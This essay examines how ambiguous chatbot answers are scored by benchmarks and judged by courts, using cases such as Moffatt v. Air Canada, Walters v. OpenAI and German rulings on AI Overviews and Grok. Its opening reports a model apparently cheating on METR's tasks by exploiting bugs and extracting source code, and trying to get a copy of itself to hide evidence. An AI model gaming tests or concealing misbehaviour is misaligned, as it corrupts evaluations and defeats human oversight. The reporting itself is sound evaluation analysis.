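The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out, 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

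METR defines cheating without mentioning intention. A model cheats if it improves its result by exploiting a bug or using a strategy the task disallows. This makes sense for a measure of ability. A runner who takes a wrong turn and cuts off a mile has not run the full distance, even if she believes she has, so her time shouldn't count.

In everyday use, though, cheating involves knowing that one is breaking a rule. Anscombe's man who saws a plank without knowing that it is Smith's does not intentionally saw Smith's plank. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol may have extracted the source code in order to pass the test, and its steps seem well enough directed at that goal for an interpretationist to call them intentional. But it intentionally broke a rule only if it also represented the strategy as forbidden. METR had access to the model's written reasoning, which could contain evidence of this.

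The difference matters because METR wanted to measure the model's ability and was also concerned about a tendency to conceal misbehaviour. OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. A broken rule is enough to reject a score, but it is little evidence of whether a model would hide what it had done. METR also notes that the exact wording of a task can influence how often models cheat. If a strategy breaks the rule on only one of two readings of an instruction, someone has to decide what the instruction meant, even under the behavioural definition.

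The same problem arises for the summary "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase". A judge using MASK would have to assign the summary one answer about how the briefcase was involved. The summary doesn't give one, so it should not count as a lie. If the model consistently answered neutral questions by saying that Frank used the briefcase as a weapon, there would be some reason to call the summary a mistake about the facts. If it consistently said that the boy was carrying the briefcase, the summary was at most badly worded, unless the model chose the words to make the user think otherwise. In that case the model misled the user, but whether it also lied depends on which claim the sentence made. Calling the summary bullshit would not settle that either, because Hicks and colleagues apply the word to both true and false answers.

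## How tests mark an ambiguous answer

An examiner has to mark a false answer, but she does not have to decide whether it was a mistake, a lie or bullshit. If an answer is true on one reading and false on another, the mark depends on which reading she uses, and many marking schemes have no rule for choosing.

Researchers usually test language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. The question, the answer or both may be ambiguous. "How far apart are the two cities?" could mean the distance by road or by air, but "300 kilometres by road" is a clear answer. In the briefcase example, the request for a summary was clear and the answer was ambiguous. It would be unfair to fail a chatbot for answering a reasonable reading of an ambiguous question, but here the chatbot wrote the ambiguous summary itself.

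### Ambiguous questions

Early benchmarks focused on ambiguity in the text a model receives. AmbigQA (2020) required systems to find the different answers to an ambiguous question and reword the question to fit each answer. AmbiEnt (2023) tested whether models could recognise the readings of an ambiguous sentence and work out what followed from each.

*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) covers what a model should do when given an ambiguous task. It defines a task as ambiguous if some solutions meet all the stated requirements but are not what the person who set the task wants. By this definition, ambiguity does not depend on the model. A model may give varied answers to a clear question because it doesn't know the answer, so variation alone does not show that a question was ambiguous.

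A model can deal with such a task by guessing what most people would want, but this fails a user who wants something unusual. Kobalczyk and colleagues prefer that it ask. If every remaining solution is equally likely, the best yes-or-no question is the one that divides them evenly. When a question divides *n* solutions into groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂, the average uncertainty left after the answer is

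(*n*₁ log₂ *n*₁ + *n*₂ log₂ *n*₂) / *n*.

With eight possible programs, the uncertainty starts at 3 bits. A question that splits them four and four reduces it to 2 bits, but one that separates a single program from the other seven reduces it only to about 2.46 bits on average.

Kobalczyk and colleagues suspected that models were worse at choosing questions than at producing solutions, perhaps because their training text contained few clarifying questions. So they had a model write several possible solutions, then picked the question that best divided those solutions. This worked better than having the model think only about what to ask, both in Twenty Questions and in programming tasks.

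Hopkins, Boggust and Suresh, in *Chatbot Evaluation Is (Sometimes) Ill-Posed*, also want chatbots to ask for clarification more often. Their examples include a request for a picture of America's founding fathers, which could come from a history student or from someone planning an imaginative retelling. They suggest that a chatbot could ask for more information whenever its probabilities show enough uncertainty. However, such a chatbot would also question users about clear requests that it found difficult, and it would not ask about an ambiguous request that it always interpreted the same way.

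### Tests that accept only one solution

Programming benchmarks show what happens when an examiner has one solution in mind and doesn't say so. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects. A model gets a description of a problem and the existing code, but not the tests used to judge its solution.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI concluded that at least 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. In 49 cases the tests required particular implementation details, in 26 they checked for functions that the problem description had not mentioned, and in the other 7 they had various faults.

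One description asked for a change to a program that draws diagrams of code, so that it would take account of notes about data types. The tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", but that name did not appear in the description. A correct solution would therefore fail if the programmer had given the function a different name. Another description covered one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a repair that had fixed three faults.

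The 82 problems make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. The flawed tests also favoured models that had seen the original solutions in training. In one problem, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to the later version of the software that introduced this setting. A test that depends on an examiner's unstated intention can therefore measure whether the model has already seen the answer.

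OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. The auditors counted a gap in a task's description as a fault only when the tests enforced something that nobody could reasonably infer, since a programmer can often fill a gap by studying nearby code and the project's conventions. This is a sensible standard for questions in general, because it depends on what a competent reader could work out rather than on what the examiner was thinking.

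### Instructions for marking answers

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, tried to avoid ambiguous questions. Their benchmark, SimpleQA, has 4,326 short factual questions, each meant to have a single indisputable answer. The question "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" would not qualify, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. Question writers had to ask which city or which company. Even so, Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3 per cent of the questions are faulty. One was about the distance between two cities but didn't specify driving or flying. Another was about an exhibition of John Lennon's Rolls-Royce that took place in two years.

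A version of ChatGPT marks each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. It marks an answer correct if the answer fully contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it. It marks an answer incorrect if the answer contradicts the reference, "even if the contradiction is hedged". It marks an answer "not attempted" if the answer neither contradicts the reference nor fully contains it.

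One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst. The answer "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect because it adds a false name. An answer that names Weghorst but says van Dijk may also have scored is incorrect too.

These definitions work well for hedged answers and for answers with several names, but they do not cover ambiguity. Suppose a model answers, "Weghorst was running towards van Dijk when he scored." The answer contains the reference answer if "he" is Weghorst and contradicts it if "he" is van Dijk, and the definitions do not determine which reading the marker should use. Wei and colleagues read 300 marked answers and disagreed with the automatic marker on only two, but ambiguous answers may be rare in that sample, so this is little evidence of how well the marker handles them.

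Instructions for marking similar questions vary. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) follows SimpleQA in marking a false statement incorrect even if it is hedged. It also allows some imprecision in numbers, accepting "115k" and "124k" as well as "120k", but not "113k". *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) includes "Correct Vagueness" among its conditions for marking an answer correct.

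The instructions in *Cortex* (2026) count an answer as not attempted if it is "too vague to make a factual claim", but as incorrect if it is incomplete. Under SimpleQA's own definitions, an incomplete answer with no contradiction is not attempted. But when Wei and colleagues had a person answer 1,000 of their SimpleQA questions as a check, they counted some incomplete answers as incorrect, such as a year where the question asked for a month and year.

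*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a more generous standard. An answer is correct if it "matches, implies or covers" the reference answer, and the marker ignores expressions of doubt. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" arguably covers the right name, although SimpleQA marks it incorrect.

The same differences could affect how "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase" is marked. Suppose the question is how the briefcase was involved, and the reference answer is that the boy was carrying it. A marker could call the summary correct because one of its readings matches the reference answer, incorrect because the other contradicts it, or not attempted because it's unclear which reading is meant. If the summary got different marks on two benchmarks, the marking instructions might be the only reason.

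### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Marking schemes also influence what models learn to write, since developers train models to score well. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models invent answers. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

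"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces some false answers to pre-training. Most birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper predicts that a pre-trained model will give false answers about at least 20 per cent of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors. The analysis classes every plausible output as either valid or an error, so researchers would need a rule for classifying ambiguous statements before they could apply it to them.

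In right-or-wrong marking, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with probability *c* of being correct earns *c* points on average, so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues imagine one model that always signals its uncertainty and never invents an answer, and another that differs only in guessing whenever it is unsure. The second model will score higher. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), many of the best-known benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

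Right-or-wrong marking can encourage a precise false answer over a vague true one. For example, Kalai's birthday is in autumn. On a test that required a date, "sometime in autumn" would be true but earn nothing, while "30 September" would have a chance of earning the point.

Wei and colleagues describe a way to discourage guessing, which is to subtract *p* points for a wrong answer. A guess is then worth

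*c* − *p*(1 − *c*)

on average, and it beats "I don't know" only if *c* is greater than *p*/(1 + *p*). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer when it is more than 50 per cent confident. With a penalty of 9, it should be more than 90 per cent confident. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, because they think an extra test for hallucinations will have little effect if all the others still reward guessing.

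Training can make a model guess more often, even if the model doesn't intend to bluff, because guesses earn more points. It could make ambiguous answers more common in the same way if examiners marked them generously.

### Five rules for an ambiguous answer

An examiner could use any of these rules:

1. Mark the reading that the model intended.
2. Mark the reading that most competent readers would find natural.
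3. Mark the answer correct if it is true on any ordinary reading.
4. Mark the answer correct only if it is true on every ordinary reading.
5. Ask the model to clarify the answer, then mark the clarification.

Only the rule about the intended reading requires the model to have an intention. It also requires evidence of that intention, such as reasoning the model wrote before the answer. If the model intended neither reading, the rule gives no mark. Quizzes do not follow this rule strictly even for people, since a contestant who meant the correct answer, "cats", but said "rats" would be marked wrong.

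The natural reading of an answer depends on how readers understand it. An examiner marking the answer about Weghorst could show ten football fans the question and the answer, and ask who they thought "he" was. If nine said Weghorst, she would have good reason to mark it correct. If they split evenly, there would be no natural reading and she would need another rule. Choosing the reading that would most benefit the reader would not help, because she already knows the right answer.

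Accepting any true reading never fails a model for a claim it may not have made, but it also gives full marks to an answer that misleads half of its readers. Requiring every reading to be true protects those readers. Taken literally, it would also fail many clear answers. For example, "The bank approved the loan" is false if "bank" means the side of a river. Under either rule, graders have to ignore readings that no competent reader would consider in the context.

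Besides requiring that every reading of an answer be true, an examiner has to require that the answer contain the information she asked for, as SimpleQA does. "A Dutch player scored" has no false reading, but it doesn't answer the question.

An examiner can ask for clarification without trying to discover what the first answer was intended to mean. Suppose a quizmaster asks who was president of the United States in 1905 and a contestant says "Roosevelt". The quizmaster will probably ask which Roosevelt. If the contestant replies "Theodore", he gets the point, even if he had not thought about Franklin until then, because the quizmaster is testing whether he knows the answer, not whether his first reply expressed it. An examiner can treat a chatbot's clarification the same way. She should then report that the model needed a second attempt, because a user who didn't ask for clarification would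 have seen only the ambiguous answer.

### How the rule changes the score

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are true on every ordinary reading, 8 are false on every ordinary reading, and 12 are true on one reading and false on another. Each of these 12 has a natural reading, which is true in 7 cases. An examiner who disliked all five rules might instead give half a mark for each of the 12.

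| Marking rule | Marks for the 12 mixed answers | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended reading | 1 for each true reading the model intended | 80 to 92 |
| Most natural reading | 7 | 87 |
| Any reading true | 12 | 92 |
| Every reading true | 0 | 80 |
| Clarification | 1 for each correct clarification | 80 to 92 |
| Half marks | 6 | 86 |

The range for the intended reading assumes that the model intended one of the readings each time. If it intended nothing in 5 of the 12 cases, the examiner could mark only 95 answers. If the model clarified its answers by choosing between the two readings at random, it would get 6 of the 12 right on average and score 86, the same as with half marks. A score of 86 after clarification would therefore be no evidence that the model knew which reading was true.

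The choice of rule can also decide which of two models scores higher. Suppose a second model gives no ambiguous answers, and 85 of its 100 answers are true. It beats the first model by 5 points if every reading must be true. It loses by 7 points if any true reading is enough, by 2 if only the natural reading counts, and by 1 with half marks. If a published comparison did not state its rule, readers could not tell that the ranking depended on it.

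Penalties make the difference larger. With a penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer, the first model would average −1 point per question if the examiner counted the 12 mixed answers as wrong, 0.08 if she counted them as not attempted, and 0.2 if she counted them as correct.

The rules also reward different ways of answering. Suppose a model is 60 per cent confident that the boy was carrying the briefcase, and thinks the only other possibility is that Frank used it as a weapon. If wrong answers aren't penalised, the model can expect 0.6 points for stating clearly that the boy was carrying it. The ambiguous summary gets 1 point if any true reading is enough, 0.5 if ambiguous answers get half marks, and 0 if every reading must be true. Training a model on the first of these rules would therefore encourage ambiguous answers, much as right-or-wrong marking encourages guesses.

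If an ambiguous answer has two opposing readings, giving it half a mark would not encourage ambiguity. One reading is always at least 50 per cent likely to be correct, so the model could expect to score at least as well by stating that reading clearly. With three or more possibilities, the most likely one might have only a 40 per cent chance of being correct, and an ambiguous answer worth half a mark would then score higher on average than a clear guess.

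The best rule for a test of how well a chatbot informs people is to mark an answer correct only if every ordinary reading of it is true. This rule depends on what users might come to believe, so the examiner doesn't need a theory of the model's mind. She should also penalize clear falsehoods, so that guessing doesn't become more attractive than admitting ignorance. An ambiguous answer should score less than "I don't know", because a user who picks the wrong reading ends up with a false belief. Publishing all three figures, 80, 8 and 12, would be even more informative, because readers with a different purpose could apply another rule.

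### When a chatbot outputs "likely"

Some answers are vague without having two separate readings. In *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, Kejriwal (2026) wrote that a model might, for example, use "likely" for a probability of 80 per cent while a human reader took it to mean about 65 per cent. The underlying research is *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), later published in *npj Complexity*.

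Tang and colleagues took their human figures from an earlier survey, in which 123 people gave a probability for each of 17 phrases. The researchers put the phrases into sentences and tested several models on them, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One of the 15 short sentences was "They will likely launch before us." The model had to give the probability, from 0 to 1, that they would launch first. The researchers reduced random variation in the models' answers as far as they could, and compared the answers with the survey.

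GPT-4's median probability for "likely" was 15 percentage points away from the human median. Ballon says in *When "Probably" Isn't Enough* that people took the word to mean roughly two-thirds, while GPT-4 often put it closer to four-fifths. The medians were the same for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". In the 2024 version of the study, GPT-4 differed significantly from people on 12 of the 17 phrases, and GPT-3.5 on 11. The human sample was small, and Tang and colleagues doubt that it represents the wider population.

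A more important limitation is that this experiment tested what number GPT-4 gave when someone else's sentence contained "likely", not what probability led GPT-4 to write "likely" itself. In a second experiment, GPT-4 had to choose a word. One question listed the heights of 20 specimens and asked how likely the next one was to be below 99. Twelve of the 20 were below 99, so the evidence suggested a chance of about 60 per cent. GPT-4's choices were more consistent than random ones, but it often kept the same word when the evidence became stronger. This experiment did not establish that it used "likely" to mean 80 per cent either.

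Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested both directions with 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave each model 11 expressions without a surrounding sentence and compared the numbers it gave with results that other researchers had combined from 20 human studies. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but generally gave higher numbers. The gap was somewhat smaller for "likely" and "probable" than for "unlikely" and "improbable", although the evidence for this was weak.

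They then gave each model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word to describe that probability. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model what number the word represented. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5. A model that always answered 50 in the second conversation would be off by an average of 25 points, and a few small models did worse. The stronger models therefore choose these words in much the same way as they interpret them. This makes Kejriwal's account of what happens when a chatbot writes "likely" more plausible, but it is not direct evidence about a model's own estimate of an uncertain event, because the researchers supplied the probabilities.

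Suppose a chatbot estimates in its reasoning that the chance of rain is 80 per cent, and answers, "Rain is likely tomorrow." The user takes this to mean 65 per cent. The answer is not wrong, because both chances count as likely. A dry day would not make it wrong either, since an 80 per cent chance of rain leaves a 20 per cent chance of none. But if it rained on only 40 of 100 days for which the chatbot had given this answer, that would be good evidence that the chatbot was using "likely" wrongly or estimating the chances badly.

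"Likely" is also vague, not ambiguous. People give it somewhat different numbers, but they do not fall into groups with distinct meanings. "Possible" is closer to ambiguous. Petridis and colleagues report that people in earlier studies tended to put it either near 0 or near 50 per cent. Some may have taken it to mean that something cannot be ruled out, and others that it might well happen. The human average was about 37 per cent and the models' average about 51, but the human figure may describe hardly anyone's use of the word.

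The user underestimated the chance of rain because the chatbot replaced a number with a vaguer word. It would be slightly misleading to say that he misheard "likely", because he understood it in the ordinary way. If the chatbot had never computed a number, he would have had no particular probability to get wrong. The answer was true but less informative than it could have been, which could matter if he would cancel a picnic only when the chance of rain was above 70 per cent. Kejriwal told Ballon that a system should ask what a user means by such a word or show how it is interpreting it. The chatbot could have written "80 per cent" here, and an examiner who wants to test its estimates should ask for numbers.

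"Frank hit the boy with the briefcase" has a more serious fault than "Rain is likely tomorrow", because one of its ordinary readings is false. An examiner testing whether summaries inform their readers should not give it the mark. She can withhold it without deciding whether the model intended the false reading, and without recording the summary as a false claim. If the model's reasoning showed it intended the true reading, she would have a reason to credit the model with understanding the report, but the summary would still need rewriting.

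## How courts read a chatbot's ambiguous statement

A judge has to use the rule the law provides, unlike an examiner, who can choose a marking rule to suit her test. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the court was judging lawyers who had relied on ChatGPT. In other cases, claimants have sued the company that ran a chatbot. The court then has to decide what the chatbot's sentence claimed before it can decide whether the claim was false.

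Under German law, courts must interpret a statement as an unbiased and reasonable audience would understand it, regardless of what the speaker intended or how the offended person understood it. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, quoted this rule from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court when it interpreted two AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's AI writes above its search results. Judges start from the wording, then consider the surrounding text and the circumstances, as far as the audience could recognise them.

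Courts developed this rule for human speakers. If the clerk's ambiguous summary about Frank and the briefcase led to a lawsuit, he could prove that he had understood the report and still lose. A chatbot's lack of intentions therefore doesn't prevent courts from applying the rule. If a model's reasoning included the fact that the boy was carrying the briefcase, this would affect the legal meaning of its summary only if readers could see that reasoning.

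### A refund after the flight

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately "or have already travelled" could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel. According to that page, the policy did not cover requests made after the journey.

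Moffatt paid full price for two flights and applied for a partial refund, which Air Canada refused. One of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that the reply had linked to the correct policy.

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which does not require an intent to mislead. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and had negligently made a representation that was "untrue, inaccurate, or misleading". Moffatt also had to show reasonable reliance on the representation and a resulting financial loss.

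Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

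The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the tribunal did not need to know. This fits Stone and Stojnić's view that people should judge the same dialogue the same way, whatever mechanism produced it.

The chatbot's sentence was not really ambiguous, since "already travelled" is hard to read any other way. But the word "misleading" in the legal test could matter when a sentence is ambiguous. Suppose a chatbot writes that customers can apply "within 90 days of their flight", and the airline accepts applications only before departure. The sentence is true if it means only the 90 days before the flight, but false if it also includes the 90 days after. A customer who reasonably read it the second way could argue that it was misleading without having to prove it false.

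### Whether readers take the words as fact

Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation over a summary written by ChatGPT. A journalist named Riehl had asked it to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit he was writing about, and the summary falsely stated that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and of embezzling money from the Second Amendment Foundation. In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

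Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, LLC* (2025) reports that the judge gave three separate grounds for her ruling. The first was that the summary had no defamatory meaning. In Georgia, a statement can be defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as "describing actual facts about the plaintiff". The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the summary that way. Riehl already knew about the lawsuit and knew from experience that ChatGPT could be wrong. After an hour and a half of further research, he knew the summary was untrue. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) reports that the judge also relied on ChatGPT having "repeatedly warned" him about inaccurate information.

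This ground confuses what a statement means with whether its reader believes it. A warning that a summary may be wrong gives the reader a reason to check it, but does not change what the summary means. Riehl could find out that the summary was untrue only because he understood it as a claim about Walters. A simpler reason for rejecting Walters's lawsuit is that he did not show that Riehl ever believed the claim, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) also mentions. A reader who knew nothing about the lawsuit ChatGPT was summarizing might have believed the claim, and the ruling would protect a company less in that case.

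German courts have been less willing to let companies rely on readers' caution. In August 2025, the chatbot Grok's account on the social network X posted a list of German organisations that it described as heavily dependent on state funding. The list included the campaign group Campact, which supposedly got a "high share" of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly, and Grok's operator offered no evidence to the contrary.

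LG Hamburg (2025), a regional court, banned the claim in a preliminary order. It saw no reason to think users would stop treating Grok's posts as factual claims just because an AI had written them. Grok described its statements as based on facts, so users were likely to give them special weight. The court also held that the operator had adopted the statements as its own by presenting them on the account.

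In the Munich case, a publisher and its subsidiary complained that Google's overviews linked them with scams. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI text blindly. LG München I replied that a speaker is normally liable for a false statement even if people could disprove it with more research. It compared the overview to a complete claim on a front page, which many people read without turning to the article inside. The overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

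The German and American rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the readers were in different positions. Riehl had seen several warnings and knew about the lawsuit independently, while someone who searches for a publisher may know nothing about that publisher. But even if Google had added a warning to every overview, the Munich court would probably still have asked how an ordinary user understood the text, since it did not think that being able to check a claim removed responsibility for it.

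### False, or open to a false reading

In a dispute in Frankfurt, plastic surgeons objected to an AI Overview about penis enlargement, which stated that surgeons sever the part of the penis hidden inside the body and move it to the outside. "Sever" could mean cutting through the organ or cutting it loose from what holds it in place. The plastic surgeons said that patients would take it the first way and be frightened off, although the operation cuts only ligaments.

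The court rejected their application in September 2025. According to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit*, the judges accepted that the sentence might be alarming on its own. They still found the text "ultimately not false", because the bullet points that followed explained that surgeons loosen the ligaments, so someone who read the whole overview would understand the operation. But they also wrote that health information must meet especially strict standards of accuracy, clarity and "unambiguity".

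The surgeons had relied on competition law, so the ruling does not show exactly what a court would require in a defamation case. But it illustrates how surrounding text can clarify an ambiguous sentence. If a chatbot wrote "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase" and then "The boy dropped it as he fell", most readers would understand that the boy had been carrying the briefcase.

In the Munich case, the context made matters worse for Google. The overviews mixed the publisher up with other companies, and their first listed source was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher. One overview stated that the publisher relied on phone calls that had never happened, or sent unexpected bills after "such" calls. The wording is confusing because nobody can send a bill after a call that never happened.

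LG München I took the chatbot's statement to mean that the publisher billed people on the basis of calls that had not taken place, or had not taken place in the way the publisher claimed. The court called this reading by no means remote, and it did not have to rule out all others. Read this way, the statement was a factual claim, which the court treated as untrue and banned.

The court applied a stricter test to conclusions that the text did not state. The publisher also wanted a ban on the claim that it sold subscriptions and collected debts dishonestly. Readers might infer this, but neither overview stated it. Under German law, a court can ban an implied claim only if it is a factual claim that readers cannot help inferring, because otherwise speakers would have to anticipate and reject every possible inference.

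This distinction matters for the briefcase summary. A reader who concluded that Frank was a danger to other children would be drawing her own inference. But if she concluded that Frank used the briefcase as a weapon, she would be relying on one of the sentence's two ordinary readings, so the company could not defend itself by blaming her inference.

The Munich ruling is a provisional order, and a court could still reach a different result in full proceedings. In June 2026, a Google spokesperson said the company disagreed with the ruling and planned to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026).

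### Three rules for two readings

Suppose the chatbot gives the summary to people who have never seen the report, and Frank sues the company for defamation. He did hit a boy, so he can complain only about the suggestion that he used a weapon. The result depends heavily on where he sues and what he asks for.

In Illinois, the innocent-construction rule favours the company. The state's Supreme Court set out the modern version in *Chapski v. Copley Press* (1982). A court reads the statement in context and gives the words their natural and obvious meaning. If the statement then has a reasonable innocent reading, it is not defamatory per se, so the claimant has to prove a financial loss. The court does not ask which reading is more likely, but it should not strain to find an innocent one.

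The rule does not fit the summary perfectly, because neither reading makes Frank look innocent. But the reading in which the boy has the briefcase is reasonable and contains no accusation about a weapon, so Frank would probably lose unless he could prove the summary cost him money. Deciding the case this way is like marking an answer correct if any ordinary reading of it is true.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a different approach in its 2005 decision about Manfred Stolpe, a former head of Brandenburg's state government. A political opponent had claimed that Stolpe spent more than 20 years in the service of the East German secret police. The claim could mean that he had knowingly worked for them or only that they had used him as a source.

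The court distinguished between penalties for what someone has already said and orders about what he may say in future. A court may not award damages based on a harmful reading unless it gives convincing reasons for ruling out the harmless ones. Otherwise, people might keep quiet for fear that a judge would misread them. An order about the future threatens free speech less, because the speaker can avoid it by saying clearly what he means. If he won't, a court can ban the ambiguous statement based on any harmful reading that is not far-fetched.

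Under this rule, Frank could probably stop the company from repeating the summary, but he could not get damages for it. The company could still publish "Frank hit a boy who was carrying a briefcase." The court would only have to find that the weapon reading was false and not far-fetched, without having to find that the original summary was false.

The reasoning works better for people than for chatbots, because a person can decide to speak more clearly next time. After the publishers complained, Google's search produced new overviews with a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. This was close to the clarification that the Stolpe decision requires. But LG München I held that there was still a risk of repetition, because Google had not formally promised to pay a penalty if the old claims came back, and nobody could rule out that its algorithms would produce them again.

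Under another rule of contract law, often called *contra proferentem*, a court reads a term against the party who drafted it if the term is still ambiguous after the usual methods of interpretation. The drafter could have chosen clearer words, and the other party often had no chance to change them.

The summary is not a contract, so the rule does not apply to it directly. It would apply if an insurer's chatbot wrote a policy that promised the boy's parents a payment "if Frank hit the boy with the briefcase". Because the ambiguity counts against the insurer, the parents could rely on whichever reading fit the facts, and claim the money whether Frank used the briefcase as a weapon or only his fist. The rule does not depend on what the chatbot meant, or even on which reading is more natural.

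A court that reads ambiguity against the drafter must decide who drafted the words. A landlord who has a chatbot write a lease and gives it to a tenant would normally count as the drafter, so any ambiguity would count against the landlord, not the chatbot's developer.

### Fault when nobody wrote the sentence

A speaker's state of mind matters again when the law requires fault. Judge Cason's second ground in Walters's case concerned fault, and her third concerned damages. According to Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host’s Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025), she held that Walters would have lost even if a reasonable person had taken the summary as fact. He was a public figure, so he had to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

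This seems very hard to prove about a sentence that no employee wrote. OpenAI's warnings show that it knew ChatGPT made mistakes, but a newspaper also knows that some of its articles contain mistakes. That general knowledge is different from knowing that a particular sentence about Walters was false.

Ambiguity makes actual malice harder to prove. A journalist who wrote "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase" and thought only of the true reading would not know that she had published anything false. To prove actual malice against a chatbot company, a public figure would have to show that somebody there knew of the summary and noticed the false reading, or recklessly ignored it. Evidence that the model represented the false reading would not obviously help, because the legal test concerns the company's knowledge, and a model's internal state is not an employee's belief.

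A complaint can give a company some of the knowledge it lacked. The Munich publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026 and then sent the complaint again through its online form. Google asked for more information on 24 February. Once a company has received a complaint, it can no longer say it did not know about the statement or the interpretation its critics object to. But the chatbot can later make the same claim in different words, and the company may not know about the new version.

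Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that said the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts after seeing such claims. One ground for rejecting Walters's claim was that the only known reader had not believed the text. If a court decides Wolf River's case on its merits, it will not be able to reject the claim on that ground, but it might still have to decide what Google knew or should have done.

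Courts can avoid these questions when the claimant only wants the statement to stop. German law does not require fault for such an order. The higher regional court in Hamm issued one against a cosmetic clinic in 2026, in a judgment published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW. The clinic's chatbot had told a user that the clinic's two directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both were doctors, but neither had that qualification.

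The clinic argued that its chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, so no human decision lay behind its answers. Nobody could tell whether the error came from the wording of the question, faulty training data or missing safeguards. The court accepted that no person had decided on each answer, but held that the clinic's decision to use the chatbot was enough. After the complaint, the clinic had added an instruction and a filter to stop the chatbot from using the German word for a medical specialist. The court took this as proof that the clinic had enough control over what its chatbot told people.

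Wheeler appealed to designers' intentions to explain why ChatGPT's sentences can be true or false. The Hamm court used the clinic's decision for a narrower purpose, to determine who was responsible for the chatbot's words. The clinic had not intended to claim that its directors were specialists, since its website described them correctly. The court allowed a further appeal. Its order allows fines of up to €250,000 only for culpable breaches, so fault could become an issue again if the chatbot repeated the claim.

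The lack of a human author counted against Google in one respect. LG München I classed some of the claims about the publisher as opinions, which German law protects strongly even when they are harsh or unreasonable. But the court gave Google's interest less weight, both because the opinion rested on false facts and because an algorithm produced the overview, which did not express anyone's conviction. If more judges adopt the second reason, a chatbot's opinion will get less protection than the same words from a person who believed them.

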